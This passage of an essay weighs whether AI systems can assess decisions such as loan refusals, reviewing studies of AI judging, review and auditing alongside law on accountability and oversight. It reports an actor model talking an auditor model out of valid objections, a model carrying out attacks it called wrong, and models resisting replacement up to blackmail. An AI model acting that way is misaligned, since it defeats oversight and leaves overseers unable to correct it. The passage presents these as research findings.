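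The reviewers compared each item with a verdict the machine had already recorded, which may have inclined them to agree. The machines agreed less with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.50 on the citations from agents that used the system. GPT-5.5 found full support for 31% of those citations, while the other two found it for 21% and 22%. GPT-5.5 was more lenient about how much support is enough, which reading the source doesn't settle.

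Chen and colleagues also report a mistake that their automated review missed. Their collaborators expected schizophrenia to affect connections between brain networks more than connections within them. An AI agent tested this in many ways and counted every statistically significant difference as support, even when it went in the opposite direction, so the hypothesis seemed to succeed almost every time. A person noticed the error while reading the code and results. After correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

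The team then added a check that a result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Anyone can now run that check, including a machine, but somebody first had to notice that it was missing. In Kant's terms, that person was using something like reflective judgement and produced a rule that determining judgement could then apply. The example has limited significance, since a competent statistician would already have known the rule. In a later trial on 60 short cases, the automated review let through none of the 16 invalid analyses, but the researchers had assembled those cases after adding the check.

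### Two court cases

Deciding legal cases is a harder test, because judges have to apply law whose meaning the parties dispute. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago Law School and Shivam Saran have twice given language models a case that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

The first was an appeal based on a real war crimes trial from the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the main legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the experiment, varied two things. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The judges also received one of two non-binding precedents, either one that supported the conviction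 or one that supported overturning it.

Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to 31 judges and later to 91 law students. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 25 times on each of the four versions. The full trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written.

The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. GPT-4o, by contrast, upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it and in about three-quarters when the precedent was against it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time,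 compared with 40% of the judges.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. Most lawyers would probably say it was right to do so, since that work had no bearing on whether he had aided the crimes. But the law students had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

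War crimes appeals are rare, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute for its second replication. A woman is badly hurt in a car accident and sues the friend who was driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but the Kansas law in the experiment caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

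Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed this experiment, varied three things:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived.
- The accident happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
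- Either the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic person.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. The share of judges who applied the correct law varied greatly between versions:

| Correct law | More sympathetic party | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) |
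|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas (cap) | Passenger | 33% | 18% |
| Kansas (cap) | Driver | 100% | 33% |
| Nebraska (no cap) | Passenger | 100% | 54% |
| Nebraska (no cap) | Driver | 75% | 75% |

Each version had only about eight judges on average, so no single figure means much. But the judges seemed reluctant to impose the cap. They applied it in 31% of their cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

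The judges' "errors" were departures from the law as Klerman and Spamann had defined it. GPT-5's perfect score therefore measures conformity to that definition, and Posner and Saran give two reasons why a departure might sometimes be justified.

South Dakota's standard may permit more than one answer. Under it, courts consider where the injury occurred and where the parties' relationship was centred, as well as where the parties lived. One judge applied Kansas law to two Nebraska residents because their shared home state "seems trivial in view of the number of Kansas contacts". Posner and Saran are not sure that this was wrong. Without the South Dakota cases, the judges' average across the four Wyoming versions is 77%, which is still well below GPT-5's score but no longer close to the 50% expected from guessing.

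The other reason is justice, since the cap would leave a seriously injured woman with a third of what the court thought her injuries were worth. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down this one in 2019, after the judges had taken part. Legal realists hold that judges do look beyond the formal rules and sometimes should. They think such departures help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance, so in their view a judge who always followed the law would be a worse judge.

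Still, a judge who ignores the cap because it is unjust can give the same verdict as one who misreads the file. Posner and Saran think some of the judges got the passenger's home state wrong. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. The judge who dismissed the shared home state was reducing the woman's award, so that judge was not trying to avoid the cap.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but the older GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed the law only half the time. Some of the weaker models avoided the cap much as the judges did, perhaps because their training text contains many objections to such caps. Models can evidently pick up this attitude, but the newest ones did not act on it when asked which law applied.

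Nobody asked GPT-5 whether the cap was unjust or whether a court should look for a way around it, so its formalism shows how it answers a formal question. A lender that asked a similar model whether the twelve-month policy required the refusal would get a reliable "yes", but would not learn whether the model could identify what was wrong with the policy.

### Reviewing the rules that agents follow

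A study of software comes closer to testing whether machines question rules. Programmers who use AI agents often add a text file of instructions for the agents to their project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. These instructions may be false, out of date or pointless, and no program can check for all of these problems.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 proposed changes to these files and human reviewers' comments on them. They checked whether each concern raised in the comments was well founded, partly by seeing whether the change's author had acted on it, and kept 1,962 concerns of 16 kinds. They then gave three AI reviewing tools the same changes, with access to the rest of the project, and two people counted how many of the concerns each tool also raised.

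The researchers could reconstruct enough of the projects to score 1,912 concerns. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found 3.9% of them, Claude Code found 3.2% and Codex found 1.3%. All three together found only 6.9%. These are the numbers for some of the kinds:

| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
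| A command or link won't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The instruction has no value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The instruction should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All 16 kinds | 1,912 | 75 | 62 | 25 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need judgement. They group the last two kinds with concerns about whether an instruction is in the right place and whether it addresses the right reader. The best tool found only 2.2% of the concerns in that group. But the table doesn't fit their conclusion very well. OpenCode and Claude Code each found 5 of the 98 concerns about the most basic question, whether an instruction should exist at all, which is better than their overall averages. The tools did worse on instructions that were accurate but useless.

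The tools also missed at least 93% of the commands and links that wouldn't work, and nearly all of the formatting problems. Noticing a broken link doesn't take practical wisdom, so something other than a lack of judgement must explain much of the result. Codex's reviews, for example, were often cursory, and 141 of the 446 were shorter than 600 characters.

The standard also limits the study because it included only concerns that people had already raised, so a tool got no credit for finding a real problem they had missed. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of these concerns a second human reviewer would have found independently. People reviewing the same document often notice different things, and 6.9% would look less bad if another programmer found only 20%. Each tool reviewed each change once, without web access, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

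At least one of the supposed mistakes was probably not a mistake. A file described Java 21 as the current long-term version of the Java programming language, and a human reviewer confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code both said that the latest was Java 25, which Yang and colleagues describe as an invented version. Oracle released Java 25 as a long-term version in September 2025, so the models were right by the time of the test, although the human reviewer was presumably right when the file was first reviewed.

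The comments on real projects are better evidence that machines seldom question a rule unless asked. Human reviewers called an instruction worthless in 5.6% of their comments and questioned whether it should exist in 3.9%, compared with 0.4% and 0.2% for AI reviewers. Formatting made up 19.0% of AI reviewers' comments but only 2.8% of people's. Developers may have designed the AI reviewers to work this way, but a team that relied on them would rarely hear that one of its rules was a bad idea.

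Yang and colleagues suggest another cause that would matter outside software. The reviewing tools automatically load a project's instruction file as instructions, and in several cases they followed the rules they were supposed to review. A lender could easily create the same problem by pasting its lending policy into a machine evaluator's prompt as rules to apply. It would then have told the evaluator to accept the policy before asking it whether a refusal was right.

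### Right answers and right reasons

Verdicts that match the answer key can also mislead, because an evaluator may have reached them by a method that will fail elsewhere. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, later published in PNAS as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) investigated this using ratings of news sites. Co-author Walter Quattrociocchi has argued that language models substitute word probabilities for evaluation.

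Researchers gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and transparency about ownership. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They did less well on the sites it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable. A second rating service used a three-level scale, and the models agreed with it on more than 90% of the sites at either end. Of the sites in the middle, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

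All three models were more likely to reject a reliable site if it was right-leaning. Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on the page had mattered most. For unreliable sites, the answers included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". This suggests that the models were partly reacting to vocabulary, as the image classifier that Tasioulas describes reacted to snow. Such vocabulary is common on unreliable sites, but careful right-leaning newspapers use some of it too.

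The evidence for this is indirect. A model's list of important words may not describe how it reached its answer, and the models saw only a homepage, which rarely shows whether a newspaper corrects its mistakes. A person who saw only the homepage might also have relied on tone. All three models are now old. But high agreement on the obvious cases gave the researchers little information about the cases in the middle, where an assessor is most useful.

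Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, draw the general distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They use "moral performance" for producing morally appropriate answers and "moral competence" for producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They want evidence of competence because it helps predict what a model will do in untested situations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, gives the example of deciding who should receive an organ transplant.

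According to Haas and colleagues, current tests do not establish competence, because a model may have imitated the right kind of reasoning from its training text. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, and people in different societies accept different answers. Haas and colleagues do not judge any model, but they recommend both tests designed to confirm competence and adversarial tests designed to expose its absence. For a loan evaluator, the paired files that differ only in why the applicant left her last job would be a confirmatory test. An adversarial test might fill her file with phrases common in the files of people who default.

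Some philosophers have started to test more than verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests give too much weight to the verdict and too little to the reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral tests for language models use scenarios in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, and that few examine whether a model can tell that it needs more information. In their experiments, models generally did better than untrained people on standard scenarios, but several did worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. A loan file is more like the scenarios with irrelevant details. The applicant's reason for changing jobs might be one line in a forty-page application, with nothing to indicate that it matters.

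The reasons people give may not be what drives their decisions either. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but none mentioned sympathy in their explanations. Three of the 31 judges wrote explanations that supported the opposite of what they had decided, while none of GPT-4o's 100 explanations did. Posner said in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons an AI model gives drive its decisions, but on this evidence the same is true of federal judges.

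### Talking an auditor round

An assessor also has to stand by a sound objection when the other side argues against it. Rohit Krishnan tested whether a machine evaluator does this and described the result in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in Strange Loop Canon. One AI model, the actor, made a decision about a purchase, a request for access to a system or the release of an AI model, and presented its evidence. A second model, the auditor, decided whether the evidence met a written policy's requirements. Krishnan designed all 150 cases so that the evidence was relevant but insufficient.

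The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. In 12% of cases, an auditor that had initially objected changed its verdict to compliant, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. In one example, a model performed well enough overall to be released but did badly for small businesses, and the policy required this weakness to be disclosed or fixed. The auditor saw the problem immediately. The actor admitted it, then suggested approving the release with a disclosure and leaving the rest to later testing. Krishnan says that in cases like this, a missing requirement is reduced to a caveat, which is then treated as permission.

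In the 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor never wrongly found compliance. If the true rate of this error had been 12% there too, the chance of seeing none in 25 cases would be only about 4%, so the replies probably made a difference. Krishnan also reminded the auditor not to treat confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as evidence. This reduced the rate from 12% to 4%, and the remaining failures were all in cases about releasing a model.

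Krishnan considers a stricter remedy. An auditor that has called a requirement unsupported could approve the decision only if it received evidence that met the requirement, or if it withdrew the requirement and explained why. But as Krishnan points out, a good argument may contain no new facts. An auditor that never changed its decision in response to an argument would be a poor one. An auditor has to tell whether a reply answers an objection or only makes it sound less serious, and the rule can't make that judgment.

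This experiment shows that one familiar safeguard, having a second model check the first, can fail even after the second model has found the problem. The experiment had no human auditors for comparison, so it doesn't show that machines give in more easily than people. Mythos 5 also failed after recognising a problem. It could usually say that an attack was wrong when researchers asked, but often carried it out anyway.

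### Applying a standard and questioning it

Current models often apply a clear standard at least as consistently as experienced people do when they have the material they need. GPT-5 did this even with South Dakota's standard, which is vague enough for federal judges to disagree about it. Much of what auditors and compliance officers call judgement is this kind of work, such as deciding whether commission counts as income. Premise 3 is probably already false for this work.

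The evidence on questioning a standard is weaker and mixed. The physics models sometimes correctly contradicted the official answers. The AI reviewers of instruction files rarely said that a rule was pointless, but their developers may never have asked them to look for such rules. In the court experiments, the models only had to say which law applied. None of these studies gave a model a clear rule, a case in which following it would be wrong, and an explicit request to point out such cases.

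A lender could make that request for every refusal, asking the evaluator whether anything in the file would have led the people who wrote the policy to make an exception. A current model would very likely pick out the refused applicant's reason for moving, but it might also find something sympathetic to say about most of the other refusals. If it flagged nine files out of ten, somebody would still have to work out which objections were good, and the lender would have saved little. Yang and colleagues measured how many human concerns the tools found but not how many of the tools' concerns were worth raising, so the lender can't tell from their results whether this would happen.

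Premise 3 is also meant to be a reason for preferring people, but the experiments support that preference less than its defenders might expect. Human reviewers did question rules more often than machines did, and one of them caught the error in the schizophrenia analysis. But the federal judges departed from the law so unevenly that nobody can tell how many were correcting an injustice. If a machine evaluator hasn't questioned a lender's twelve-month rule, the lender can't assume that a compliance officer will.

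## Who should answer for an assessment

Even if a machine evaluator spotted bad refusals more reliably than any compliance officer, premise 4 would still rule it out, because a machine cannot answer for its verdict. People who defend this premise often have other concerns too. A refused applicant may want somebody to hold responsible if the assessor is wrong (answerability), an assessor who could have been in her position (reciprocity), or one with no interest in finding that the lender was right (independence). These demands are separate, and a human assessor can meet one while failing another. For example, the manager who wrote the twelve-month policy can answer for a verdict on it but is hardly independent.

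### Answering for a verdict

The argument from answerability to a human assessor runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on assessments and suffer from bad ones, so somebody must answer for them.
2. Nobody can bear consequences without having something to lose, such as money, a licence or a reputation.
3. A machine has nothing of this kind to lose.
4. Whoever answers for an assessment must also have made it.

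Therefore a person must make it.

The first three steps are plausible. After Continental Vending went bankrupt, the US government could prosecute its auditors, but prosecuting their adding machines would have been pointless. The fourth step is much weaker, because people and firms regularly answer for work they did not do. For example, the partner in charge of a large audit answers for it but has probably not matched any of the invoices to payments.

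Under audit law, a firm already answers for its trainees' work. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 allows only individuals and firms to be auditors, so KPMG's AI agents could not sign an opinion however well they worked. When the auditor is a firm, one person, the senior statutory auditor, signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf, but being named in this role does not create any civil liability they would not otherwise have. In the United States, the report on a listed company carries the firm's signature, and the firm names the partner in a separate filing. A firm could answer for a machine's verdict in the same way.

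The Financial Reporting Council's guidance is compatible with this. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists human review as one of four ways to gain confidence in an AI tool's output, alongside the tool's design, its certification, and staff education and governance. How much of each a firm needs is "a matter of professional judgement". A firm that had tested a tool thoroughly might therefore review its output more lightly, but its human auditors would still be accountable. In June 2026 the CCAB, which represents accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI. The draft, discussed in ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, also leaves accountability with professional accountants.

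A firm can pay damages for a verdict that nobody there understands, but it can't explain that verdict. If the applicant asks why the assessor upheld the refusal of her application, telling her that the evaluator is right 98% of the time doesn't answer her question. Somebody has to understand her case well enough to defend the verdict, or withdraw it if they can't defend it. This is a good reason to have capable people available when someone disputes a verdict, but it doesn't show that they must have reached every verdict themselves.

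Liability can also fall on people who had little control over the mistake. Germer, writing for fellow accountants in Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, gives the example of an AI tool that leaves out a tax obligation. The output is coherent, and the accountant cannot see what is missing. If the accountant signs, they are liable and the tool's developer is not. Germer objects that accountants are taking on the developers' risk without payment. A further problem for premise 4 is that making someone answerable does little to prevent errors they cannot detect.

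### A human decision or a better one

Legal scholars discuss a closely related question, whether people have a right to a human decision. EU law grants a limited one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically.

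There are exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases she can still ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. The UK, whose law began with the same text, loosened the restriction in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the right to human intervention.

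Article 22 covers the refusal itself, not every assessment of the lender's system. A person could reconsider the applicant's case while a machine evaluator searched all the lender's refusals for patterns.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) examines the best argument on each side of the debate and finds both inadequate. Cox calls the sides humanists and machinists. Humanists often appeal to explanation. A person affected by a decision wants to know what justifies it and what actually produced it, and wants the two to match. Cox calls an explanation in which they match an aligned explanation. Humanists argue that modern machine-learning systems are too opaque to give one, so people should make the decisions that call for one, such as court rulings.

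Cox replies that a conscientious human judge often can't give one either, and illustrates this with an invented case. Turner sees an empty driverless car heading for a crowded intersection. She hacks it to make it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. The judge thinks two theories of how to decide the case are equally likely to be correct. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body to save others. Under the other, acting out of public necessity is a complete defence. The judge also thinks a mistake would be equally bad either way, so it is rational to flip a coin.

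The coin favours Turner. But the judge should not mention the coin in the opinion, because both theories imply that the case has a clear answer and that deciding it by a coin is wrong. The judge therefore writes that necessity is a complete defence, although the coin settled the case. Cox argues that the same mismatch between stated and actual reasons arises in less evenly balanced cases, whenever judges respond rationally to doubt about what they ought to do.

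The argument is ingenious, but it applies less well to auditors. A public audit opinion doesn't describe the auditor's doubts either, but the auditor has to explain significant judgements in the working papers behind it. An assessor could record there that approving and refusing the loan both seemed defensible, and explain how they chose. A machine evaluator could keep such a record too, although somebody would have to test its accuracy.

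Machinists argue that if humanists value some quality in a decision, such as fairness or respect for the person, we should want decisions with that quality, whether a person or a machine makes them. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument. The law professor Aziz Huq is its best-known defender. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq thinks we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", though he concedes that people may make some decisions better than machines do.

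Individual appeals to a person can even make things worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of an automated grading system. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and human reviewers wrongly raise those marks, total errors increase. Borrowers who are good at complaining might gain a similar advantage. The article proposes reviewing and improving the system's overall performance instead of concentrating on single cases.

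Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. This objection is strong against a credit score but weaker against a language model that reads the applicant's letter about why she changed jobs. The model might still give the letter too little weight.

### When nobody is sure what "better" means

Cox's own objection to the Better Decision Argument is that the people building the machine may not know which decisions are better. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, meaning doubt about what one ought to do that remains even when all the facts are known. It differs from disagreement because one person alone can have it. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its builders want, because the builders may not know what they should want.

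The obvious solution is to choose the most plausible standard and build it in. Cox argues that this can be irrational because it ignores what is at stake if the standard is wrong. Suppose the lender is 90% confident that it should apply the twelve-month policy strictly. On that view, approving the applicant would be a minor mistake. But the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that it owes her individual consideration, in which case refusing her would be a serious wrong. If the minor mistake has a cost of 1 and the serious one a cost of 100, the expected costs are:

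$$\text{approve: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0.1 \times 100 = 10$$

The lender should approve her, even though it thinks the strict policy is probably right. A system that followed only the most plausible view would refuse her. The figures for how bad each mistake would be are invented, and real ones may not exist. Cox warns that rival theories of what we ought to do may share no scale for comparing their mistakes, and offers no general solution.

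This doesn't automatically give people an advantage. A compliance officer may apply the policy without considering the chance that it is wrong, and a language model can do the calculation above if somebody supplies the numbers. Cox mainly criticizes the older approach of giving a machine a fixed objective. Engineers are also working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives and ask people questions. Cox thinks chatbots might help judges notice conflicts among their principles.

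Cox suggests asking how many cases people should settle at once, which the article calls the scope of choice. A driverless car needs a policy in advance, because there is no time to deliberate when something runs into the road. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so they may do better to decide them one at a time. Cox does not claim to know the right scope in general.

For the lender, this is a more useful question than whether people or machines are better. The lender could decide once which error rates its model should equalise, and judge unusual refusals as they arise. But using one machine evaluator for a million files may settle more than the lender intends, because any flaw in how it judges will affect all of them. A hundred compliance officers would treat similar applicants differently, which is unfair, but their disagreements might alert somebody to a question the lender had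 not considered.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judgement that would survive even if machines made better decisions. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken as technology improves. Their alternative is an account of democratic equality, which they call role-reversibility:

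1. In a democracy, those who make decisions about others should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions.
2. A machine is not open to them, since nobody can put it on trial or send it to prison.
3. So a machine that judges citizens violates democratic equality, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this affects what it means for her to reach a verdict. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

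Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions the first step, despite opposing AI judges elsewhere because they do not decide for the right reasons. The paper argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, suppose its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own rules because they are otherwise tempted to favour people like themselves. A machine might need different safeguards, such as rules that citizens have approved.

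The reply works only if role-reversibility matters because of its effects. Some people may think that being judged by an equal matters in itself, just as having a vote matters even when it doesn't change the result. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. It describes mercy as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

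Human judges don't always satisfy the ideal. A US immigration judge decides whether people may stay in the country, but as a citizen the judge will never have to ask for asylum there. The ideal also fits criminal trials better than most AI assessment. When an auditor checks whether a lender's model refuses too many reliable older borrowers, there is no defendant whose place the auditor might one day take. Mercy would be inappropriate too. A financial auditor who overlooked a misstatement out of compassion for the managers would fail the people who rely on the accounts.

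Reciprocity matters most when an assessor reviews one person's case on behalf of the state, as in an appeal against the loss of a disability benefit. It matters less for the loan, because the lender is a private company and its well-paid compliance officer may be unlikely to be refused credit. The applicant also isn't asking for mercy, because she thinks she should have got the loan.

### Assessors with no stake in the answer

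The demand for independence comes from long experience of companies that reported on themselves. Germer traces the modern audit opinion to the crash of 1929, after which the public stopped taking companies at their word. An auditor has to meet three conditions:

- The auditor is independent of the organisation under examination.
- The auditor has unrestricted access to the underlying records.
- The auditor applies a standard set by an outside authority.

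In the Accounting Today article, Germer argues that AI developers' evaluations of their own models fail all three. The developer decides what "reliable" means, trains the model to meet that definition, tests it and reports the results. Auditors would treat such a report as a management representation, which is a claim by the people under examination rather than independent evidence.

A second article, Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, is mostly about assessors' access to evidence. Developers keep secret their models' weights, much of the training data, and the reward models that scored outputs during training. An auditor denied the equivalent financial records would have to issue a disclaimer, stating that there was too little evidence for an opinion. Germer rejects the objection that AI changes too quickly to audit. A bank's auditors test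 the controls over the system that processes its millions of transactions, rather than examining each one. Germer wants a public agency that could compel disclosure, accredit outside assessors and restrict the use of systems that nobody can vouch for.

The comparison is persuasive about self-assessment, but Germer overstates how closed the present system is. The UK's AI Security Institute, which reported Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, is a government body outside the company that built the model. However, its work depends largely on access that developers choose to give, and it does not set a standard that models must pass. An auditor would also learn less from a model's weights than from a company's ledgers, because nobody can simply read from billions of numbers whether a model will treat applicants fairly. Permission to run many tests on the model might be more useful. Outside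 auditors have also failed. Continental Vending's auditors, like most, were paid by the company whose accounts they examined.

Germer also asked some chatbots about their reliability and got replies agreeing that a user could not fully verify it. These replies add nothing to the case, because by Germer's own standard they are another management representation.

None of Germer's three conditions requires the assessor to be human. An outside body could run a machine evaluator from a different developer, give it full access to the lender's files, and have it apply a regulator's standard. That evaluator would satisfy the conditions better than a compliance officer whose manager wrote the policy and decides her bonus.

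An assessor can also have independent interests but still share the faults of what it assesses. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 100 applicants. A reviewer who misses 20% of wrong refusals, regardless of their cause, leaves 20 of the 100 in place. A second copy of the model has no salary at stake, but whatever led the first copy to refuse will probably lead the second to agree. If it misses 80% of these cases, it leaves 80 in place. Both reviewers might be equally accurate on a random set of files, so an overall accuracy score would not reveal the difference.

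Using another company's model should help, but perhaps not enough, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. All three models that Loru and colleagues tested were more likely to reject a reliable news site if it was right-leaning. Human colleagues can share faults too. When banks refused loans to married women who lacked a husband's signature, a second loan officer would probably have upheld the refusals. The lender therefore can't assume that a person will make different mistakes from the system under review, and needs to check this for any assessor, human or machine.

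Governments and companies are starting to adopt the idea of outside assessors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety". They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

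These auditors would partly meet Germer's first condition, although each company hires its own. The commitments, as reported, don't guarantee full access to records or a standard set by someone outside the company. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that the companies will write at least some of the standards themselves.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a credit-scoring system can also generally check for itself that the system meets the Act's requirements. The applicant's lender could therefore buy a system that complied with the Act even though only its maker had assessed it.

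### An assessor that resists correction

Even if a firm can answer for a machine's verdict, and a machine can be independent, someone could still want people to have the final say, because a machine with its own judgement might refuse to be overruled.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a version of this worry in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained language models on three sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent of roughly the kind Aristotle admired, who is honest and just but also values autonomy and has a sense of its own dignity. The second described a subordinate agent that accepts the goals people give it, and the third described a generic helpful and harmless assistant. To produce the training examples, a model answered a question, criticised its answer in light of one set of principles, and rewrote it.

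The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements, such as that gaining as much power as possible was the best way to achieve their goals. They also put larger models into simulated workplaces. In some, a model read emails saying that the organisation planned to replace it or require human approval for its actions, and the researchers measured how often it acted against the plan.

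The virtuous models endorsed more of the statements that would be dangerous coming from a very powerful AI, and they resisted human intervention more than the subordinate ones. Giving a generic model extra training in virtue also made it endorse more of these statements. But the subordinate models were the most willing to help users with harmful requests, such as spreading misinformation or making weapons. If the lender's evaluator were trained to act on its own judgement, it might resist when people tried to withdraw it, but if it were trained to obey, it might approve whatever refusals a manager wanted.

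The result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the virtuous principles explicitly encouraged autonomy. A different account of virtue might put more weight on humility and on accepting correction. The workplace test also counted arguing and asking for reconsideration, as well as blackmail, as resistance. An auditor is supposed to argue when a client wants a sound objection dropped, and the machine auditors in Krishnan's experiment failed because they sometimes gave in too easily. Del Pinal and colleagues say their measure concerns dispositions that would increase an AI's autonomy and potential control over people. It doesn't show what goals such an AI would pursue.

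Still, the experiment is a reason to distinguish an assessor's freedom to object from its power to stop people from acting. An assessor could criticise the twelve-month policy as strongly as it liked while people kept the power to overrule it, retrain it or switch it off. They would need that power even if its judgement were usually better than theirs, in case it went wrong in a way nobody had foreseen. But they could have the final say without assessing every refusal.

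The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require a person to make or confirm each decision. But when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

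These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems like the lender's. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, though an overseer who is aware of it can still approve two hundred refusals in a morning.

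## Whether human reviewers use their judgement

Premise 5 is that people asked to assess do exercise judgement. A compliance officer isn't exercising judgement if she approves whatever the lender's system recommends, or if she overrules the system because she dislikes computers.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows bad advice, for example by upholding a wrong refusal because the system recommended it, and an error of omission when she misses a problem that the system did not flag. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own opinion. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI models that use other software, people often stop relying on a machine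 because of its false alarms.

Fluent output is one cause of automation bias. A trainee who doesn't understand something often writes about it vaguely, so the manager knows where to look. Farrell (2026) tells accountants in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* that AI gives no such warning, because its work looks excellent throughout, even where it is wrong.

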